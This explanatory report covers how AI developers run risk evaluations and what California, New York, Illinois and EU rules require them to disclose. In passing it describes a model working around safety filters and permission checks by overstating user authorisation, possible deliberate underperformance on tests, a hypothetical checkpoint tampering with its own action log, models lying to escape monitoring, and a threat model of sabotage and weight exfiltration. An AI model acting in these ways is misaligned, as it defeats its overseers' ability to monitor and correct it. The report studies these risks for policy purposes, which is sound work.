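# What AI developers should disclose about their risk evaluations

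## What are risk evaluations, and when are they run?

A risk evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI model could cause serious harm through what it can do, how it tends to behave or how its safeguards fail. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text, rather than programming in each ability, and then test them to find out what abilities they have gained. A new model may therefore turn out to have more knowledge of viruses, or more skill at breaking into computers, than anyone at the company planned. The results help a developer decide whether to continue training the model, whether to let staff work with it, whether to sell it and how tightly to guard it. Developers publish some results, share some with governments and keep others internal.

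### What the tests measure

Many evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to get harmful work out of it. The American developer Anthropic describes one such evaluation in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Testers gave the model two long virology tasks in which it had to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

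Other evaluations look at behavioural tendencies, or what a model is inclined to do without being asked. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

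Safeguards are measures meant to prevent people from misusing a model's capabilities. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a separate filter that blocks them. Testers try to get around these safeguards, and a method that works is called a jailbreak. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the usual capability test into four steps:

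1. Work out the ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks, stand-ins that indicate whether the model could do the dangerous thing.
3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. If it can, act on that, for example by holding back the release or stopping training until the risk is under control.

When the model fails at step 3, developers infer that it is probably safe. That conclusion follows only if they thought of every relevant route to harm, if failing the proxy implies failing the dangerous task, and if they elicited the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend these assumptions when the concern is misuse by people. They see no way to do so at present when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it might take a route no human had considered or underperform on purpose.

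Proxies can mislead in the other direction too. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model must design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies and assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. But the automatic grader can pass designs that would never yield a working virus and reject some that might. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

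Evaluation methods differ greatly in the time and work they require. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models from the leading companies, sorts its evaluations into three levels of effort. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and write-up. Tests with some manual work, such as a search for new ways to attack the safeguards, take one to two weeks. The deepest studies take several weeks. They include full red teaming, in which experts probe the model at length, and sometimes uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. But time before a release is short, so its pilot scheme starts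 with the quick tests and goes deeper only if they find something surprising or worrying.

### From plan to update

Before a model exists, its developer can start the evaluation process by writing down which abilities would be dangerous and what level of each would call for stronger protection. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers then look for precursors, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough for testers to notice the precursor in time, and nobody can reliably predict that gap.

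During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Company policies differ on how often to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research nonprofit that also tests models, compares the rules of twelve companies. Microsoft checks for early indicators during and after the first long phase of training, and again before deployment. Google DeepMind may test when a training run finishes. The Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

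From here, this section uses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example. Early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems, so the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before internal deployment, when a developer's own staff start using a model for real work. Anthropic had never held such a review before. Staff got an early version on 24 February. The company's tests then revealed what it called "a striking leap in cyber capabilities". Without human help, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

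Anthropic also put safeguards around the model, including filters that check incoming requests about chemical and biological weapons, and controls on who may bypass those filters. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for cyberattack skills, weapons knowledge, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct or stop a model. Such evaluations, when run shortly before customers or the public get access, are called pre-deployment testing. Because of the cyber findings, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work.

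A model's abilities can still grow after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. UK AISI suggests testing again when a developer connects the model to new tools, such as web search, or lets customers fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. It also suggests retesting when someone outside the company publishes a new jailbreak or better software for letting a model carry out long tasks. Either one makes the old test results out of date, even though the developer has changed nothing.

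### Why the same model gets different results

A test score applies only to the version of a model that was tested and the conditions of the test. For example, a model with safety training may fail a bioweapons test because it refuses to answer, so testers learn little about its capabilities. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several of its scores on known weapons from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered them, though even that version refused occasionally. It ran its automated tests on novel weapons with the final version. Readers could easily miss this mix of versions, because Anthropic writes in its summary of findings, two pages earlier, that the evaluations there all used the final snapshot.

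For other purposes, evaluators should test the guarded version. The public gets Fable 5.1 with its filters on, so a study of what ordinary users experience should use Fable. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but looser safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Whether "the model" is dangerous therefore depends on who is using it and through which product.

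Results also depend on the effort that testers put in. Better prompts, further training, web access or the ability to run code can all raise a score. METR warns that without dedicated work on these, an evaluation may significantly underestimate what a model can do. An early test with basic tools and a later one with good tools may produce different results even if the model has not changed.

Anyone comparing reports from different months also needs to know which version of a test the developer used, because model rankings can differ between versions. Anthropic recently updated a set of virology questions that include images. On the new version, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old version, Opus 5 was ahead, 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems fair given that the experts who took the test averaged 0.221.

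### Who runs the tests

Most risk evaluations are internal, meaning the developer's own staff run them. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Internal evaluators can access every model snapshot and start testing early, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

In a contracted evaluation, the developer commissions an outside specialist, usually under confidentiality terms. The distinction between contracted and in-house evaluations is unclear, because outsiders may help build a test that the developer then uses itself. For example, Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science.

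Independent evaluators choose their own questions and draw their own conclusions, though their independence varies. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, under an unpaid agreement. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could see its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on its own earlier work, and ran a few tests to complement them, so most of its new evidence came from the developer. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

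UK AISI says that government evaluators can draw on national-security expertise that companies and nonprofits lack. Like other outside evaluators, they can also check a company's claims without having a stake in them. The institute does not think such tests can certify a model as safe, because it considers the science too young.

### How publishing results became a habit

Developers now report their tests in documents that descend from the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They suggested that every trained model should come with a short document describing its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. They were mainly concerned with fairness, and one of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. AI companies kept the name or changed it to "system card", and added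 to the contents. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than two hundred pages long. "Model report" here means any of these documents.

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release, and to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. The first company safety framework appeared that September, after METR had introduced the idea. In such a framework, a developer states which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

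As a result, developers customarily publish a model report on the day of release. Release became the usual disclosure trigger, the event that obliges a developer to report, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since turned parts of the custom into law. Reporting is now becoming less closely tied to release. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available, and the company now also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models.

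### Which evaluations, when, to whom and in how much detail

A developer that discloses its evaluations makes four separate choices, and it can be open on one and closed on another.

A developer chooses which evaluations to report. It might publish results for a model's final snapshot but not earlier ones, or report capability scores but nothing about how the model behaved while staff were using it.

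When to run an evaluation and when to publish it are also choices. METR's (2026) observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. They became public almost seven weeks later, on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model.

The audience for a disclosure may be the public, a regulator or a few trusted outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information about a model's capabilities, use, safety measures and governance that developers could put in public system cards or in private periodic reports under the new laws.

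The amount of detail can vary even within a single document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic showed METR a good deal of non-public information for the study. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to state that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing.

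## What do current laws require developers to disclose?

Until 2026, developers in the United States largely decided for themselves what to disclose about their risk evaluations. California's SB 53 now requires some disclosures from the largest companies. New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modelled on it, and the European Union has its own rules. All three state laws require a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer must also send a state agency summaries of the risks from its own staff's use of its models, and the agency keeps these summaries confidential. None of the three states requires a developer to publish its full test results.

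### Whom California's law covers, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), calls it the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models.

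The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training run. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

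Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, have to report on risk. A smaller frontier developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a very capable model and comply without mentioning any tests.

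Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to this in a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. They argued that small companies can also build risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed to advise on frontier AI had also cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since lower revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. Legislators partly conceded the point by writing into the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year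 whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one very large incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

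- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded risks arising from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, risks arising from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

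Many risk evaluations fall outside this definition. A developer might find that its chatbot worsens some users' mental health or helps with thousands of small frauds. These harms are serious, but they do not come from a single incident of the required size. The outside groups that tested Claude Mythos Preview looked at harmful manipulation, which the definition does not list as a separate risk. Many developers report such findings voluntarily.

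### What a developer must publish at release

SB 53 requires disclosure when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

A developer can let its entire staff work with a model for months without deploying it in the legal sense. It can also give the model to an outside evaluator such as METR without having to publish a report. Selling it to even one customer counts as deployment, because the law sets no minimum number of users. The few partners that received Mythos Preview were third parties using the model, so on a plain reading of the law, Anthropic deployed it.

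Before or at the time of deployment, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report. Besides the basic facts that smaller developers give, the report must summarise:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its own framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
4. the other steps the developer took to follow its framework for this model.

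The framework is the safety policy that each large developer must write, publish and review at least once a year. It describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the management of risk from internal use. California does not prescribe thresholds or tests. The Assembly committee describes the law as very light-touch because it requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard for the explanation.

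The duty to summarise covers assessments that a developer conducts *pursuant to* its framework, so what it must disclose depends on what the framework says. A developer with a detailed framework has more to report than one with a vague framework. If a research team runs a worrying experiment that the framework does not call for, the public has no clear right to hear about it. However, the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises to test for a capability at every release can no longer legally skip the test.

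Developers have similar latitude over updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, and each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Companies change their models often, so their criteria greatly affect how often they must write new reports.

The law also sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. A developer can comply by including them in its system card. Anthropic already publishes long system cards, so the requirement adds little to its existing practice. Another company might comply with a few paragraphs. Legislators encouraged developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices, but did not require them to.

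The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks either. These prohibitions are broader than the reporting duties because they also cover voluntary statements, such as a blog post claiming that a model passed its safety tests. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may therefore leave out a good deal, but it takes a legal risk if what it publishes gives a false impression.

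### What California receives in confidence

A large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. The office does not have to agree to the schedule.

This duty is the only part of SB 53 that regularly gives the state test-based information about models that nobody outside the company can use. But it covers only assessments that exist, and the law does not directly require developers to carry one out every quarter. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and then follow that description. A developer whose framework provides for one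 such assessment a year might have only one summary a year to send.

The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request government documents. The California Legislature explained in the law that publishing these assessments might endanger people or make it harder to deal with an incident.

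It is less clear what the office is supposed to do with the summaries. It must review developers' reports of "critical safety incidents" and, from 2027, publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year. It and the Attorney General may also pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. But the law contains no express duty to review the internal-use summaries, no express power to pass them on and no requirement to publish an annual digest of them.

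Incident reports can also disclose how a model behaves. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and state whether it involved internal use. Most kinds of incident require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer therefore has no incident to report if a model lies to escape monitoring during a test designed to elicit such lies, but may have to notify the state within 15 days if the model does the same thing during ordinary work for an engineer.

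### How legislators narrowed the bill

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and would have required outside audits. After the veto, Newsom convened the working group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on disclosure.

The version under discussion that summer would have required much more of it. The committee described that version, with changes Wiener had agreed to make, in an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July. Compared with the law as enacted, a large developer would also have had to:

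- publish the results of its risk assessments, rather than summaries, and explain why the evidence led to those results;
- publish how much time and access each contracted evaluator had before deployment, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits the developer placed on the evaluator's work or freedom to speak;
- explain why it decided to deploy the model, how it reached the decision and what the limitations of its assessments were;
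- publish whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and notify the Attorney General the first time a model reached one;
- publish its assessments of the risks of internal use, on a schedule set out in advance in days.

The fourth item, which has no equivalent in the enacted law, would have required developers to tell the state when a model reached a dangerous capability. This would have applied even if the developer discovered the capability halfway through training and never planned to release the model.

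In its September analysis, the committee listed the main concessions and attributed them to "opposition concerns". Legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Developers would instead give confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, which had covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", to a single incident.

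*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that the final version of the law also dropped a requirement for companies to report code theft. Under the enacted text, theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The article also lists permission to redact trade secrets as a late change, but the July text already contained it.

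In July the committee had argued for publishing the internal-use assessments because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while the transparency reports cover only released models. It said publication would let experts and the public, as well as officials, understand those risks and prepare for them. To support openness more generally, it cited the working group's comparison to the tobacco industry, which knew from its own research that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. In September, when the assessments were no longer to be public, the committee used the same point about early risks to justify the confidential summaries. It had expected the bill to give "insight and scrutiny" from training onwards, but now expected it to give "some insight and scrutiny".

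Confidentiality did not satisfy the industry groups, which called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. They also thought it better not to require sensitive material at all than to make companies justify each redaction. In support, they quoted the working group's advice that developers should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and give advance notice to those who can fix them.

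That advice gives them less support than they claimed. The working group wrote in the same passage that developers can make general details about risks public without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. The full passage suggests publishing a summary that leaves out the dangerous specifics. The July bill would have allowed roughly that by letting companies redact their published assessments. The enacted law keeps even the summary secret. A better argument for secrecy is that companies may be franker with an agency than with the public, but the law sets no minimum content for the summaries, so California has no assurance of getting that frankness.

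Anthropic supported the narrower bill. It wrote to the committee that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Without a law, companies in a close race might have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, even if developers disclose nothing new as a result. Anthropic was already doing most of what the bill would require of its competitors, which helps explain why a developer would support it.

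Other supporters of regulation thought SB 53 was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the law as a first step that lets the public and independent experts criticise company practices. The advocacy group objects that transparency alone is not enough. A developer can publish an alarming result, release the model anyway and still comply with every reporting duty if it followed its own framework.

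### What New York and Illinois change

New York has adopted almost the same requirements as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments added a transparency report like California's, due at or before deployment, with the same four summaries. The amended act also defines deployment and catastrophic risk the same way.

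The final text of New York's law, Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), differs from California's law in its details. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. Because the framework determines which assessments a developer must summarise, a more exact framework could lead to a fuller report. It is not yet known how much more detail New York will require.

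New York also gives its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more control over the internal-use summaries than California does. Developers must send them every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California the developer can set the schedule alone, though Cooley treats the two provisions as matching. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), advises large developers to consider asking for a schedule with fewer summaries. If the office routinely agrees, quarterly reporting could become the exception, and the difference between the states may be small in practice.

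The New York office may share the summaries it receives with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. California's law does not expressly allow such sharing. The public still cannot see the summaries. New York's exemption from public-records requests appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. Regardless of that error, the office must set up a confidential way to submit the summaries and protect them from unauthorised access.

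The office's power to make rules may turn out to be the largest difference. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore require, for example, more detail about outside evaluations without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, instead of 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's owners, its offices and whom officials should contact, but no test results.

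Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act follows the other two laws in most respects. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large developer.

The engrossed Illinois bill, the version before final passage, contains two other changes that affect disclosure. Large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make the claims easier to verify. Software could then collect and compare summaries from many reports, although the format would not make the summaries more detailed. Developers must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it. Readers would then have an outsider's account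 of whether the developer followed the reporting rules. As in New York, the state agency must agree to any departure from summarizing internal-use risk every three months.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its requirement for a company disclosure statement like New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The engrossed bill gives no later start date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due from 2027, but they must summarise assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. This mismatch should matter little for companies that already have a framework under California law.

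### Federal law

With no federal law in place, state legislators passed their own. By July 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the three state laws had effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models operate in those states as well as across the country. A company could write a different report for each state, but it would gain little because the contents are nearly the same and anyone can read all the reports online.

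This standard could disappear. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets. The White House has also urged Congress to override state laws, including those that regulate AI development. Cooley points out that the laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

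SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. That option does not cover the transparency report or the internal-use summaries, which would remain required unless federal law overrode them.

Some proposals in Congress go well beyond transparency. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced model, and to give the department information about the model on request. The government would then have its own evidence and depend less on the summaries that companies chose to write.

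What a federal override of state laws would take away depends on what replaces them. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed adopting SB 53 as the national standard because it considers the law inadequate. A federal copy of SB 53 that also barred states from acting would apply California's rules nationwide, but it would remove Illinois's published audits and New York's power to add reporting duties, both of which come from later state laws.

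### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models than American law does and requires more detail, but most of the information goes to the regulator. The act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Officials can also consider other evidence, such as the number of business users, as the California working group noted in a passage that the Assembly committee quotes.

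The first duty to report can arise before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice need not contain a full account of the model's risks.

Developers give that account in a model report, as set out in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

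A signatory gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the European market. It may take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The full report covers the developer's reasons for going ahead, its evaluations and safeguards, and any available reports from independent outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples let officials see some of what the model did, which no American state provides for in its transparency report. Signatories generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

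Measure 7.1 of the code requires developers to describe the model in their report, including how they have used it and expect it to be used. This covers an important kind of internal use, which is developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office should therefore learn if a company has a new model write the code for its successor or check another model's work for signs of danger. However, the report is not due until the model reaches the market, and by then staff may have been using it in this way for months.

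Signatories disclose less to the public. They publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report should describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. Developers may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken those safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one they have already covered. California more simply requires large developers to publish a report on every new frontier model when they deploy it.

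Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, only on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The four sets of rules compared

The table covers the duties of large frontier developers in the three states, and of signatories to the European code.

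| | Disclosure trigger | Public | Confidential | Outside evaluators | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model; every three months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Summaries of internal-use assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services | Extent of their involvement | 1 January 2026 |
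| **New York, RAISE Act** | As in California, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | As in California, with a framework written "in detail"; the regulator may consider further publication duties | Summaries of internal-use assessments, to the Department of Financial Services, which may share them within government | Extent of their involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | As in New York; yearly for audits | As in California, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | Summaries of internal-use assessments, to the state emergency management agency | Extent of their involvement; the auditor's findings | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
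| **EU Code of Practice** | Placing a model on the European market, with later updates; under the AI Act, also notice of reaching 10^25 operations | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full model report, to the AI Office | Their available reports, in the full model report | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

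## What does reporting at release miss, and what could replace it?

The three American state laws all tie a developer's main public report to the release of a model. This date is convenient because companies already publish model reports on release day. But staff may have used the model for months before release, testers may learn more about it afterwards, and some models never reach customers. The example below follows an invented model to see which results a release-day report would leave out, and whether a different disclosure trigger would do better.

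### A worked example

Suppose that a large developer in California trains a model, called Model A here. These are the main events:

- Day 60: Staff test a training checkpoint. In a few runs it tampers with the log of its own actions. Staff adjust the training, and later checkpoints pass the test.
- Day 90: Training ends, and staff begin using the model to write code.
- Day 100: A biology firm tests the model under a confidential contract and finds that it gives fairly good advice on working with viruses.
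- Day 120: Staff test a version without safeguards. It does much better at biology and crosses a danger threshold in the developer's framework, so the developer strengthens its filters.
- Day 135: An outside evaluator gets access for five days and completes half of its planned tests.
- Day 140: The developer releases the model.
- Day 200: Staff retest the model with better software tools. It completes a cyberattack exercise that it had failed before release.

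On day 150, staff also start using a stronger model, Model B. The developer never releases it.

SB 53 requires a public report on Model A by day 140. The table assumes that the developer's framework calls for the tests on days 100, 120 and 135 and that it does not mention testing during training.

| Event | What the public report must contain | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60, checkpoint test | Nothing | The tampering and the change to the training |
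| Day 90, internal use begins | Nothing | The date, and how the model behaved in 50 days of use |
| Day 100, biology firm's test | A summary of the result, and the extent of outside involvement | The firm's own report |
| Day 120, test without safeguards | A summary of the result | The size of the gap between the two versions |
| Day 135, outside evaluator | A summary of the result, and the extent of outside involvement | The five-day limit and the list of unfinished tests |
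| Day 200, retest | Nothing, unless the developer has substantially modified the model | The new cyber result |
| Day 150, Model B | Nothing | The model's existence |

This is the legal minimum, and many developers would volunteer more. The developer could not safely claim that Model A had never tampered with a log, because the law bans misleading statements, but it could leave the subject out. If the developer had assessed the risks, California's Office of Emergency Services might learn something in confidence about the internal use of both models.

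Some of these omissions are more serious than others. The developer dealt with the tampering on day 60, though outside experts would want to know whether the new training stopped the tampering or taught the model to hide it. The retest on day 200 matters more to the public, because customers are still using Model A and the only report they can read describes a model that failed the cyberattack exercise. Without knowing about Model B, outsiders would wrongly assume that Model A was the company's most capable system.

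Model B has a real counterpart. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A rule based on releases would not have required Anthropic to publish any of this.

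Anthropic also disclosed a problem with models that were already in use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not cover its contractors' chats until April 2026. A report published in May 2025 could not have described the full eleven-month gap.

### Risks that begin before release

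An AI developer can endanger the public before releasing a powerful model, by using it internally or just by having it. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, accepts that AI developers can likewise test before release if most of the harm comes from malicious users or mass adoption.

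METR's first concern is that criminals or a foreign government could steal the model's weights and use them without any safeguards. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by shutting down its public service, and stop staff from misusing it by ending internal use. But the danger of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights, which makes training a model harder to undo than releasing it.

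Employees might also misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. Finally, the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. It could sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen even during training.

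In the example, thieves could take a checkpoint of Model A on day 60. Misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model during real work become practical concerns on day 90. A test that begins on day 135 comes too late to prevent any of these.

METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also recommends that they forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure the weights before training anything more powerful, and monitor internal use. METR still considers pre-deployment testing necessary because it can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers, but it complains that developers and evaluators neglect the other measures.

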